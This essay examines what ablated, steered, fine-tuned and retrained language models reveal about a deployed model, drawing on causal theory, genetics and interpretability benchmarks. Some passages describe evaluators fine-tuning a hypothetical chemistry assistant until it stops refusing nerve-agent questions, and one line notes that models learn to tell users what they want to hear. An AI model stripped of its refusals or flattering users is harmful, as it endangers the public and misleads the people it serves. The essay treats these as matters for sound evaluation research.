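# What retrained and ablated models show about the deployed model

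## Deployed models, changed models and the claims that link them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Companies adapt such models to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks, and the version a company puts into use is its deployed model. Developers, regulators and outside researchers want to know things that ordinary use does not reveal, such as which parts of a question the deployed model relies on, whether it holds dangerous knowledge, and how it would behave in untested situations. To find out, researchers often change the model by deleting a component, shifting its internal states or training it a little further, or they train a new model on different data. They test the result and draw a conclusion about the original model.

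Researchers test the changed model and draw conclusions about the original model, which is usually the deployed one, with its weights and internal states unaltered. Whether a finding about the changed model also applies to the original depends on what the researchers changed and what kind of conclusion they want to draw.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through the layers in order. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention part, with several units (heads) that carry information from one token's position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each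 position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

A model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. Activations, also called "internal states", are the numbers the model computes on the way from a particular input to its output. A question about ethanol and a question about benzene use the same weights but produce different activations.

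The layers communicate through a running state, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as the sum of the token's starting list and everything that earlier layers have added. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. After two layers the state at one position is

h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂,

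where h₀ is the starting list, the a terms come from attention and the m terms from the MLPs. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues worked with toy models of at most two layers, but the picture has become standard. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, use the same sum for transformers of any depth, leaving out a rescaling step that complicates it somewhat.

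When researchers remove one term from the sum to see what happens, they can also change other terms. The second MLP computed m₂ from a stream that already contained a₁, so removing a₁ also changes m₂ and anything else downstream that depended on a₁.

To train a model, a developer starts from random weights, runs the model on a lot of text, and uses an algorithm to adjust the weights slightly after each batch so that the model would have given the actual next token a higher probability. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually on far fewer and more specific examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines certain requests. It may change all the weights slightly, or leave them frozen and train small added modules (adapters).

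It is harder to say how fine-tuning changes a model's inner workings. In their survey, Barez and colleagues say that many worrying behaviours, such as telling users what they want to hear, arise during fine-tuning. They also warn that tools for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can show a new internal feature where there is none, because fine-tuning can rotate the direction in which the model already represented something. So a fine-tuned copy that behaves in a new way may have learned something new, or it may be using something the original model already had.

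### Three families of intervention

A model with weights w gives the output f(x; w) on input x. The mildest change a researcher can make is to x, by rewording a question, adding a worked example or cutting a sentence. The output is then f(x′; w), and the model is still the same. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) defend this view. They identify a language model by its architecture and weights alone, and treat prompts, content filters and the rule for picking a word from the probabilities as background conditions of a test. Taken strictly, their criterion makes any fine-tuned copy a different model, however small the difference.

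*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a basic intervention as fixing some variables at chosen values while every other variable keeps its own rule. Setting a model's input and overwriting one of its activations both count as interventions under this definition. They still differ, because every internal state follows from the model's own computation when only the input changes, but at least one does not when a researcher overwrites an activation.

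Overwriting or shifting activations during a run makes up the first family of interventions, and its general form is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on x, replaces the activation of some component S with its value from another run, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and records

effect of S = M(original run) − M(run with S replaced),

where M is a score such as the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. Ablation is the version in which the replacement should carry no information about the input. Researchers have used zero, the component's average over many inputs, random noise, and the value from an unrelated input. Geiger and colleagues compare the practice to lesion studies in neuroscience, which infer the function of a brain region from what goes wrong after damage to it. Steering adds a direction to the internal state, turning h into h + αv,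 where v is a list of numbers that tends to push outputs towards some behaviour, say refusal, and α sets the strength. None of this touches the weights, so the next run is the original model again.

The second family changes the weights of an existing model from w to w′. It includes fine-tuning, unlearning (which aims to remove chosen knowledge) and pruning (which deletes weights or whole components). These changes last and apply to every input.

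Models in the third family come from an entirely new training run. For example, a developer might remove every document about toxic compounds from the training data and train a new model from random weights, so its weights are not derived from w. The new model shares an architecture, a training recipe and most of its data with the deployed model, but its results primarily show what a model can learn from the filtered data.

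The families overlap. Setting an attention head's output to zero on every run produces exactly the same model outputs as pruning the weights through which that head writes to the residual stream. Adding the same steering vector at every position is equivalent to editing a constant in the layer below. Geiger and colleagues place representation fine-tuning, which attaches small trained modules to a few internal states, between steering and fine-tuning. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses the residual stream as a common coordinate system for analysing activations and weights.

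The families differ in practice in how much the rest of the model can adapt to the change. After an ablation it does not adapt at all, and the remaining weights are still those learned with the component in place. Fine-tuning gives these weights some opportunity to adjust, and retraining gives them full opportunity. In this respect, pruning without further training is closer to ablation than to the other methods in its family.

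### Off-distribution inputs and states

An input is off-distribution when it is unlike anything the model receives in natural use, for example a question with every third letter missing. The term also applies to internal states unlike any that a natural input would produce.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric example. Suppose that two activations, plotted as a point on a plane, always fall within a circle of radius r when the inputs are natural. One input produces the rightmost point of the circle and another the topmost. A patch that takes the horizontal value from the first and the vertical value from the second lands at a distance of r√2 from the centre, about 41 per cent beyond the edge, so natural inputs never produce this combination even though they produce each value separately.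 Geiger and colleagues note that steering may even act on an internal state that has the same value for every possible input.

Researchers usually read the results of experiments that alter a model as evidence about how the model naturally works. Liu and Chen (2026) write in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that this reading assumes the model could plausibly be in the altered state. Grant and colleagues argue that how much harm violating this assumption does depends on the claim being made.

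What counts as "natural" also depends on the model. A question that omits some information may be unusual for a model that always had that information in training, but routine for one that never did.

### Five kinds of claim

A hypothetical chemistry assistant predicts properties such as boiling points and suggests ways to make compounds. Each question includes a compound's name and its structural formula, a line of text that records which atoms bond to which. The developer has trained the assistant to refuse questions about chemical weapons. People might use tests on it to support five kinds of claim.

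| Claim | General form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The original model relies on X when it computes its output. | The assistant relies on the structural formula when it predicts a boiling point. |
| Need | No model can do the task as well without X, even one that trained without it. | No model could predict boiling points as well from names alone, even after training on names alone. |
| Storage | The original model's weights hold the information X. | The assistant's weights hold the steps for making a certain nerve agent. |
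| Ability | The original model can do X, with a stated amount of help from prompts or further training. | The assistant can work out those steps if the prompt contains a worked example for a related compound. |
| Disposition | The original model would do X in circumstances that nobody has tested. | The assistant would refuse to give the steps to a real customer who asked for them. |

A use claim is about one set of weights, while a need claim is about the task and so covers models that nobody has trained yet. The two are easy to confuse because both concern whether X matters. Suppose that researchers ablate the part of the assistant that reads the structural formula, and its accuracy on boiling points drops from 80 to 50 per cent. This is evidence that the assistant uses the formula, but it has no bearing on whether the task needs it, because a model trained on names alone might have found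 another way to the answer. If the developer then trains such a model and it scores 80 per cent, the need claim is false, but the assistant may depend on the formula as heavily as ever. If the new model scores 60 per cent instead, the need claim gains some support, though a better training run might still overturn it.

Storing information is also different from having an ability, partly because "ability" has more than one meaning. Harding and Sharadin hold that a model can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", a term they define for machine learning. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) sets out two further readings. On the first, a model has an ability over a specified set of inputs if it performs reliably on them. On the second, a model can add numbers if any circuit inside it can perform addition, whether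 or not that circuit is ever active. An assistant that refuses every question about nerve agents lacks the ability on the first reading, at least for plainly worded questions, but may have it on the second. The second reading is similar to a claim about storage, but it concerns a procedure rather than information. Stating how much help the model received avoids much of this ambiguity, since "can do it from a plain question" and "can do it after a day of fine-tuning" are different claims that can both be tested.

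A single fine-tuning result can support some of the five claims much better than others. Suppose evaluators fine-tune a copy of the assistant on 200 questions and answers about harmless compounds, with no refusals among them, and the copy then gives correct steps for the nerve agent. This is good evidence for the ability claim that the assistant can produce the steps after fine-tuning of that sort. It is evidence for storage only if the 200 answers did not teach the missing chemistry and the copy recalled the steps instead of working them out afresh. It provides almost no evidence about disposition, because the training removed the refusals that a customer would run into. It also doesn't show whether the assistant uses the structural formula when it predicts a boiling point.

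Reading a model without changing it also has limits. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that tries to recover some property from a model's activations. If a probe recovers the boiling point from the assistant's internal states, the information is present in them, or at least recoverable from them. Both Barez and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues caution that this does not establish that the model uses the information. It also does not show that the model stores the information, which may have come in with the question. Researchers can then erase what the probe found and see whether the answers get worse, which would be evidence that the model uses it. But Barez and colleagues point out that even if the answers do not get worse, the model may still have been using the information, with a second copy or another route now keeping the answers intact.

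Researchers use ablated, steered, fine-tuned and retrained models to study the assistant that customers use. None of these models is that assistant, so the results need careful interpretation. Each kind of change provides different evidence about the assistant, and the claims it supports depend on the assumptions that link the changed model to the deployed one.

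## Why a changed system can be evidence about the original, and why it may fail

Suppose again that the chemistry assistant gets worse at boiling points once researchers ablate the part that reads structural formulas. They conclude that the assistant relies on the formula. To get from the drop to the conclusion they need several assumptions, and with these written out the argument runs as follows:

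1. The intervention changed X.
2. It changed nothing else that matters to the behaviour.
3. The rest of the changed model works as it does in the original.
4. So the difference in behaviour shows what X does in the original.

X is whatever the researchers meant to alter, in this case the information from the formula. Evaluators use the same argument, with refusal as X, when they fine-tune an assistant until it stops refusing and then measure its ability in chemistry. They assume that the training removed the refusals without changing that ability. If one of the premises is false, the result can still look like a discovery about X.

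### Causal claims as claims about interventions

The best general defence of the argument comes from interventionism, a theory of causation. According to James Woodward's *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to claim that X causes Y is to claim that Y would change if X were changed in the right way. On this view, a claim about what X does in the original system is also a claim about what would happen if X were changed, so changing X is the most direct way to check it.

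A barometer is the standard example of how observing a value differs from setting it. Air pressure drives both the barometer's reading and the weather, so a low reading predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. In Judea Pearl's notation, P(storm | reading = low) is higher than P(storm), while P(storm | do(reading = low)) equals P(storm). The "do" marks a value that someone set from outside. Researchers who train a probe on a model's activations are likewise only observing values.

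Even with unlimited data and no noise, observation can fail to show whether a component affects a model's output. Let X be a number that stands for the formula in the question, Y the activation of the component that reads it, and Z the model's score for the right answer. If Y = 2X and Z = X + 3Y, then Z = 7X on every natural input. A second model might have Y = 2X and compute Z = 7X directly from X, without using Y. Both models would then have the same values of Y and Z on every natural input. Woodward's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contains a general version of this pair. Overwriting Y distinguishes the models, because adding 1 to Y raises Z by 3 in the first and leaves Z unchanged in the second.

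The change to X must meet four conditions, which Woodward sets out. First, the intervention must fix X by itself, overriding X's usual causes. Second, it must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Third, nothing that influences Y by such a route may also influence the intervention. Fourth, Y's other causes must keep their values. A drug trial without a placebo group violates the second condition, since being given a pill may help patients recover even if the drug does nothing. An experimenter who checks the air pressure and then sets the barometer needle to match violates the third.

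Woodward also ties the size of an effect to its background:

effect of X on Y = Y(do X = x, B) − Y(do X = x′, B),

where B stands for the values of Y's other causes. When causes interact, the same change in X has different effects against different backgrounds. A component that matters a great deal for the boiling points of small hydrocarbons might hardly matter for salts, and an average over both would describe neither.

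Sometimes nobody can make a clean change. The moon causes the tides, but shifting the moon by moving another massive object would probably affect the tides directly too. Woodward still counts the claim about the moon as causal, because physicists can use Newtonian theory to work out what a clean change would do. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects that interventionism turns one test for causation into its definition, and so rules out causal claims wherever nobody can run the test. Woodward replies that a causal claim needs only a fact about what would happen under the intervention, which people may learn in other ways, including from observation. The same reply applies to models. "The assistant relies on the formula" may be true even if every edit that researchers can make disturbs something else too. Their experiments would then leave the claim untested rather than refute it.

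Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction builds on Woodward and Pearl. Besides fixing a variable at a chosen value, an intervention in their theory can replace the variable's rule or edit it, as steering does. In each case, the other variables keep their rules by definition. Someone studying a brain or an economy can only hope that an intervention leaves the other rules unchanged. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and manipulate every variable in a neural network with perfect precision.

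### Changing X and only X

That precision applies to individual numbers, and X is seldom one. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* gives a medical example. Total cholesterol includes HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which promotes it. The same total can come from low HDL and high LDL or from medium amounts of both, and the effects on the heart may be very different. An instruction to set total cholesterol to some level therefore doesn't specify a single intervention, even if all confounding and random error are removed.

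"Remove the information about the formula" is ambiguous in the same way. Researchers could erase the component's output, replace it with the output for another compound, or delete a direction found with a probe, and the results might differ. Each result would be a fact about a particular edit. Geiger and colleagues partly address this problem. Because networks often spread a feature over many neurons that also serve other features, the researchers translate the activations into new variables that line up with the features, and intervene on those. The first premise then depends on the translation, which is a hypothesis about the model.

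Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" when it changes several variables at once. In *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, Eronen (2018) argues that psychological interventions are likely to be both fat-handed and soft, meaning that they influence a variable without fixing its value. Eronen adds that there were no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from such interventions. Fine-tuning seems to fit both descriptions, because it can alter every weight and the developer chooses the training examples rather than the resulting weights. Training an assistant not to refuse might also make it wordier or more inclined to guess. The developer has one advantage over a psychologist, a complete record of every weight before and after training, but it is hard to work out what the differences do.

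Even an edit to a single component can do more than remove information. In *The Hittite problem*, an essay comparing interpretability to espionage, Arora imagines a spy who wants to know how a foreign government is organised and can tamper with its encrypted internal messages. Erasing some of them may cause confusion and anger superiors, which reveals little about who is in charge of what. Feeding false information to particular officials reveals more. Similarly, in a network, the layers that read a zeroed activation may not treat it as "no information".

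Experimenters in other fields rarely have perfectly clean interventions either, so they use controls. A placebo gives both groups the same psychological effects of taking a pill, so those effects cancel out in the comparison. Researchers can likewise make a second edit of similar size elsewhere in the model, or fine-tune a second copy on just as many examples with the refusals left in. If the behaviour changes only after the targeted edit, side effects common to both edits can't explain the change. Side effects specific to the targeted edit still could, so the second premise is usually a matter of degree.

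### Modularity

Philosophers of causation call the third premise, that the rest of the system works as before, modularity. Boone, in *Robustness and Modularity*, explains it with a snap mousetrap. The positions of the catch and the holding bar determine where the hammer starts, and the hammer's starting position and the strength of the spring determine how hard it strikes. Pulling the hammer back by hand breaks the first relationship and leaves the second intact. If moving the hammer also changed how the spring's strength translated into force, nobody could separate the effect of the hammer's position from the effect of the spring, and it is hard to see how anyone could begin to investigate the trap.

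Boone takes the formal definition from Woodward. It requires that each equation continue to hold under some range of interventions on its inputs, and that any one equation can be disrupted without changing the others. An ablated network automatically meets the second requirement, since the later layers apply the same function as before to whatever input they receive.

Ablation can run into difficulty because a relationship that holds over some range of changes may not hold outside it. The equations for a mousetrap, for example, no longer hold if the spring is too strong for the catch. A network's later layers still compute the same functions after an intervention, but training shaped them on activations from natural inputs, and the intervention can give them activations unlike those. The same functions may then play a new role, as when an intervention opens a hidden pathway. In *Interpretability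 Creationism*, published in The Gradient, Saphra (2023) warns that such shifts can make a model behave erratically whether or not the altered feature was part of its core strategy, and can produce patterns that look meaningful but aren't. Saphra nevertheless accepts that "causal claims require interventions", and recommends running the same analysis on copies saved during training to see whether the proposed explanation fits how the behaviour developed.

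Fine-tuning and retraining alter the rules themselves. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses the general problem in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book on extrapolation that Trott reviews at length in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. One of Steel's examples is an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone gained. But with two crops, landowners had to harvest quickly, so they began renting combine harvesters and hired fewer labourers. Wages fell for villagers with little land, and rich farmers cut back on the feasts and harvest bonuses they had used to secure reliable workers. An economist with a correct model of the village before the project would have predicted its effects badly, because the project changed the relationships that the model described. Similarly, a developer who understood an assistant's components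 perfectly could not assume that this understanding still applied after further training.

Biologists often delete a gene and see no change in the organism. Sandra Mitchell, a philosopher of biology, has argued that some of these results show living things reorganising themselves around damage. Modularity would then fail in the systems that scientists most want to understand, and they would need new methods of causal inference. Boone disagrees, and distinguishes two ways of keeping a function going. An engine with a backup carburettor has redundancy, and its other causal relationships can stay as they are. An engine that responded to a failed spark plug by turning itself into a diesel would be reorganising. Boone argues that many supposed cases of reorganisation are really feedback, in which a loop pushes the system back towards a particular outcome. Feedback makes causes harder to find,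 but the individual relationships in the loop can remain stable, and researchers can still disrupt them one at a time.

A transformer's weights cannot reorganise during a run, so any compensation for an ablated component has to come from fixed rules responding to altered activations. Boone's defence of modularity therefore applies fairly well to ablation. It applies less well to retraining, because training reorganises the weights.

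### Gene knockouts and knockdowns

Biologists have two main ways of disrupting a gene to find out what it does. A knockout changes the DNA so the gene no longer functions. A knockdown leaves the gene in place and reduces the amount of its product, for example with antisense reagents, which are short strands of genetic material that interfere with the gene's messenger RNA. If both methods simply removed the product, they should have similar effects. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, review many cases in which the effects differ.

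The best-known example comes from Rossi and colleagues (2015), who studied the zebrafish gene *egfl7*, which is active in the cells that line blood vessels. Embryos injected with an antisense reagent against the gene developed severe vascular defects, while most fish with a mutated *egfl7* gene had no obvious defects. One explanation was that the reagent was toxic. To test this, Rossi and colleagues injected it into the mutants, which had no working *egfl7* for it to act on. A toxic reagent should still have harmed them, but they showed minor vascular defects or none. The team also found that the mutants, unlike the injected non-mutant embryos, made more of certain related proteins, the Emilins. El-Brolosy and Stainier report that this extra production explains the discrepancy at least in part.

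Someone who had seen only the mutants might have wrongly concluded that the gene did nothing for the vessels, because the vessels were fine without it. But the rest of the mutant fish was no longer working normally, so its healthy vessels didn't show what the gene does in a normal fish.

The inference may also fail at the second premise. The team found that mutants of another gene, *vegfaa*, increased the activity of its relative *vegfab*. Leaving *vegfaa* intact but blocking its protein with a defective version caused defects like those of the mutants, but did not increase *vegfab* activity. So the mutated gene or its messenger RNA, rather than the absence of the protein, seemed to trigger the compensation. In Woodward's terms, the knockout affected the outcome by a route that bypassed X. Similarly, mutant mouse cells without β-actin make more of other actins, and restoring β-actin did not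 reverse the increase in γ-actin. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, a later review of zebrafish research, traces much of the response to the process by which cells destroy faulty messenger RNA. It also reports that the response can appear in older fish but not in younger mutants.

When a knockdown and a knockout of the same gene disagree, either one can be misleading. Some knockdown reagents are toxic or hit the wrong target. El-Brolosy and Stainier list ten genes for which the two methods disagree, and name a proposed compensating gene for only two. The evidence in the *egfl7* case is strong because the team used both methods, ran a control to distinguish toxicity from compensation, and found a specific change elsewhere in the mutants.

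Similarly, ablation and retraining can disagree without either experiment being faulty, because only the retrained model has had a chance to adjust. The analogy is loose, though, because training has no counterpart to a response triggered by damaged genetic material, and the retrained model never had the missing part.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

The argument can also fail when its premises are true. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation that tracked every transistor and could run old video games. One at a time, they forced the input of each of the 3,510 transistors of the kind they studied high, which left that transistor permanently on, and then tried to start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They counted a game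 as lost if the system did not draw its first frame.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games lost | 1,560 |
| Two games lost | 200 |
| One game lost | 186 |
| No game lost | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors are easy to misinterpret. If a lesion to one stops Donkey Kong but leaves the other two games running, Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to call it a Donkey Kong transistor, because transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. Donkey Kong may fail because it needs an operation during startup that the other two games don't, and a fourth game might need that operation too.

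Hardly any biological experiment satisfies the first three premises so well. The researchers knew exactly what they had changed and could be sure that no other transistor had changed its behaviour in response. Their finding about each lesion was true, but it covered only the difference that one fault made to three particular programs. The phrase "what X does in the original" can easily suggest something much broader, such as the job X performs across everything the system does. A use claim avoids this confusion as long as it stays close to the experiment, as in "The assistant relies on this component when it predicts boiling points." Calling it "the boiling-point component" suggests the broader job, just as calling a transistor "the Donkey Kong transistor" does.

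The table has two further limits. Each lesion fixed a transistor in the "on" position rather than removing it, and fixing it "off" might have given different counts. The test also covered only the start of each game, so the 1,565 transistors whose lesions did no visible harm may be important later in the game.

Jonas and Kording think their lesion experiment would have been far more informative if they had controlled which code the processor was running, ideally making it repeat a single mathematical operation. Knowing in advance that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have looked for them. Researchers who study language models can control what the model is processing quite easily, by choosing inputs that differ in only one respect.

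### The extrapolator's circle

When the changed system is very different from the original, the third premise raises a question familiar to biologists and economists about how a study of one system can support conclusions about another. Steel's book describes a circularity in this kind of reasoning. Scientists study rats because they cannot do the same experiments on people. To know that rats are a suitable stand-in, they need to know that the relevant processes work alike in both. But if they already knew how those processes worked in people, they would not need to study rats.

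*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi 2019) illustrates the circle with a simple chain. In population A, X causes Z and Z causes Y. Before applying this to population B, a careful researcher checks whether X causes Z and Z causes Y there too. If both checks succeed, the researcher already knows that X causes Y in B, so the study of A was unnecessary.

Khosrowi also distinguishes three levels at which two populations can differ. The same variables may take different values, the relationships between them may differ in strength, or one population may lack a causal connection that the other has. Smaller classes, for example, might help pupils more where the teachers are better. An economist who knows this can adjust a prediction for a district with weaker teachers, but the adjustment works only if teacher quality makes the same difference in both places. In models, ablation changes the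 values that reach later layers and leaves every other weight alone. Fine-tuning changes the strength of the relationships, and a model trained from scratch may have different connections.

Steel proposes comparative process tracing as a way out of the circle. Scientists first work out the steps of a process in the stand-in, then compare it with the target only at the steps where an important difference is likely, preferably late steps through which every effect has to pass. If the two match there, many possible earlier differences no longer matter.

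The main example is aflatoxins, poisons from moulds that grow on food. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same in mice. People exposed to them have more liver cancer, but the groups studied also had high rates of hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too, and a trial would have been unethical. So researchers compared how the three species metabolise the poison. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified the poison extremely well, while rats and humans did not. This made rats the better model for humans, and nobody had to observe the whole path from poison to tumour in people. Trott adds that one marker of DNA damage was lower in rats than in human cells, which suggests treating the effect in rats as a lower bound on the effect in humans. But the comparison was between cells in living rats and human cells in a dish, so the bound is not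 very secure.

Khosrowi accepts that the method can work when scientists have already seen both the suspected cause and the suspected effect in the target and want to know whether one produced the other. Predicting the effect of something that has not happened yet is harder, because the late steps in the process have not occurred in the target. The numerical data that economists prefer therefore contain nothing about those steps to compare.

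The circle is less of a problem for language models in one way, because researchers can inspect the original as closely as the copy. They can give both the same question and compare their internal states at any layer, including the final one, through which every influence on the output must pass. Khosrowi's difficulty remains for claims about dispositions, where the circumstances of interest have not arisen. It also remains when the original refuses to answer. Evaluators make a copy that answers questions about nerve agents because the original will not, so they have no original answer to compare with the copy's. They can still compare the two models on harmless chemistry, or at the layers that process the question, but how much this helps depends on whether the important differences would show up there.

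### "A changed model is simply a different model"

A critic might reject the whole argument because a test on one model is irrelevant to a conclusion about another. Harding and Sharadin's strict criterion for what counts as the same model may seem to support this objection.

A test on a changed model can still be evidence about the original. If someone adds a millionth to a single weight, the result is a different model by the strict criterion, but in ordinary conditions its probabilities would be almost identical, and nobody would throw out a safety test because it was run on this copy. If someone makes the same change to a billion weights, one at a time, the copy may at some point behave quite differently, but there is no particular weight at which the test stops being evidence about the original.

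The number of altered weights is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Assume that changing any weight by a millionth moves some score by a millionth, up or down, and that the effects add. If the directions are random, most of the movement cancels, and a billion changes typically shift the score by about √(10⁹) × 10⁻⁶, or 0.03. If all of them push the same way, the sum is 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 1,000. Real effects would stop adding up long before that, but small changes that work together can still transform a model that random changes of the same size would leave much as it was. Fine-tuning produces changes that work together, because the training algorithm chooses each one for its effect on the same objective.

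Zeroing a component on every run produces the same outputs as the equivalent pruning. If the critic objected only to changes to the weights, which would still allow ablation and steering, they would have to accept the zeroing as evidence about the original model but reject the pruning.

Without some such rule, the objection would apply to every experiment, because every experiment alters something. A patient who has taken a drug is in a different state from one who hasn't, and pulling back a mousetrap's hammer by hand changes the state of the trap. If alteration alone made the results irrelevant, no experiment in medicine or interpretability could support a causal claim about an unaltered system.

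The critic has a point that anyone who uses a changed copy as evidence must show that it resembles the original in the respects that matter to the claim. Calling the copy "the model" can hide that need. A copy trained to stop refusing is very poor evidence about whether the original would refuse, even if the training changed each weight by less than a millionth.

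## Removing inputs: what a model uses and what a task needs

A researcher can also delete the structural formula from a question to test whether the chemistry assistant relies on it. But questions without formulas are unlike the assistant's training data, so any errors may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. Retraining the assistant on questions without formulas removes that problem, but the researcher is then testing a different model.

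Researchers have debated this choice mostly for image classifiers, small text classifiers and models of tabular data, which are practical to retrain many times. They face the same choice when they delete internal components or remove whole topics from the training data, but inputs are the simplest case.

### Two identical inputs

Suppose a data set has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are always identical. Both are +1 half the time and −1 the other half, and the label is their sign. One model computes f = x₁, and another computes f = (x₁ + x₂)/2. Each answers with the sign of f, or guesses at random if f is zero. Both models are always right on this data set.

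| Test | Accuracy, original reads only x₁ | Accuracy, original averages x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Set x₁ to zero | 50% | 100% |
| Set x₂ to zero | 100% | 100% |
| Set both to zero | 50% | 50% |
| Retrain without x₁ | 100% | 100% |
| Retrain without either | 50% | 50% |

For the model that reads only x₁, deletion correctly shows which input the model uses, since accuracy falls when x₁ is deleted and doesn't change when x₂ is deleted. Retraining without x₁ restores accuracy to 100 per cent, which shows that the task doesn't need x₁ as long as x₂ is available. This doesn't mean that the original model ignored x₁.

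The averaging model uses both inputs, but every answer stays correct when either one is deleted. Deleting one input shrinks f from ±1 to ±½, so a measure of confidence would change, but accuracy falls only when both inputs are deleted.

Retraining alone cannot distinguish two models that solve the same task in different ways. The new model learns from the same data whichever of the two the researcher is studying, so the retraining results are the same for both.

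Deleting an input can also overstate how much a model relies on it. A third model might compute f = x₁²x₂. In the data x₁² is always 1, so f equals x₂, and switching x₁ between +1 and −1 doesn't change the output. Setting x₁ to zero still cuts accuracy to 50 per cent, because of how the model handles a value that never appeared in training. Switching x₁ alone also creates unnatural inputs, because x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. All three models behave identically on natural inputs, so any test of which input they use has to go off-distribution.

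### Remove and retrain

The best-known retraining test comes from work on image classifiers. An importance method takes a trained classifier and an image and gives each pixel a score for its contribution to the answer. Nobody knows the correct scores, so researchers used to check a method by deleting the top-scoring pixels and seeing how far accuracy fell. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that accuracy might fall simply because the altered images look nothing like the training images. They proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which has four steps:

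1. Train a classifier on the original images and use the importance method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10 per cent of pixels in each image with an average colour, and make further data sets in the same way with 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent replaced.
3. Train five new classifiers from random weights on each altered data set, and average their accuracy on the altered test images.
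4. Compare this with the accuracy after replacing random pixels, or pixels that a simple edge detector picks out. Neither choice depends on the classifier, so a good importance method should cause a larger fall.

A classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was 76.68 per cent accurate on unaltered images. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels cut its accuracy to 0.5 per cent, but new classifiers trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. Missing information can therefore explain at most about 13 of the 76 points that the original classifier lost.

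The second result was that three common importance methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than random deletion on any of the three image collections, and often did worse. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random deletion.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model they evaluate is not the one for which they ranked the pixels, but they defend the inference by considering both possible outcomes. If accuracy drops, they think it "very likely" that the removed pixels were informative to the original model. If it doesn't drop, either the original model did not use those pixels or other pixels hold the same information.

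Treating a drop in performance after retraining as evidence about the original model assumes that the original had learned to use the inputs the new classifiers lack. This is reasonable on average when both are trained with the same recipe, but it can fail for particular inputs. For example, retraining without x₁ and x₂ lowers performance, even though one of the original models never used x₂.

Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs, generated by

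x = az/10 + dη + ε/10.

The label is whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only four inputs contain z. All sixteen contain the shared noise η, and ε adds a little more noise. Hooker and colleagues deleted the twelve "uninformative" inputs first. Without retraining, a least-squares model lost accuracy quickly, while retrained models lost none until deletion reached the four informative inputs. They concluded that deletion without retraining had wrongly made the twelve look important.

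But a least-squares model will generally give those twelve inputs some weight, because they help it estimate and subtract the shared noise. The original model used them, so it got worse when they were deleted. The retrained models could do without them because they could cancel the noise with the four remaining inputs. On this data, deletion was informative about which inputs the model used, and ROAR about which inputs the task needed.

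### Redundant words, leaks and blurry masks

Text is often redundant. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", a classifier might rely on "great". If researchers mask that word and retrain, the new model can use "really liked" instead, so accuracy may stay high even if the importance method correctly identified "great". To address this, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) proposed recursive ROAR in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. After each round of masking and retraining, they recompute the importance scores with the new model. The scores should now be highest for "really liked", so those words are masked next. On the 16-input data, recursive ROAR removed the inputs in the ideal order, unlike ordinary ROAR.

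The team applied it to eight text data sets and two types of network, and no importance method was best in every case. They scored each method on a scale where zero means no better than masking random words and 100 per cent means that masking the top-ranked words does all the possible damage at once. On a data set about whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored 56.7 per cent for RoBERTa, a transformer, and −13.9 per cent for an older type of network.

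The recursion solves the redundancy problem by ranking the inputs again for each retrained model, so every ranking after the first describes a model other than the original. If the original uses only x₁, recursive ROAR removes x₁, finds that the next model uses x₂, removes that too, and accuracy falls to 50 per cent. The importance method has correctly identified what each model used, but the original never used x₂. Madsen and colleagues write that retraining lets them evaluate an architecture but not "a specific model instance".

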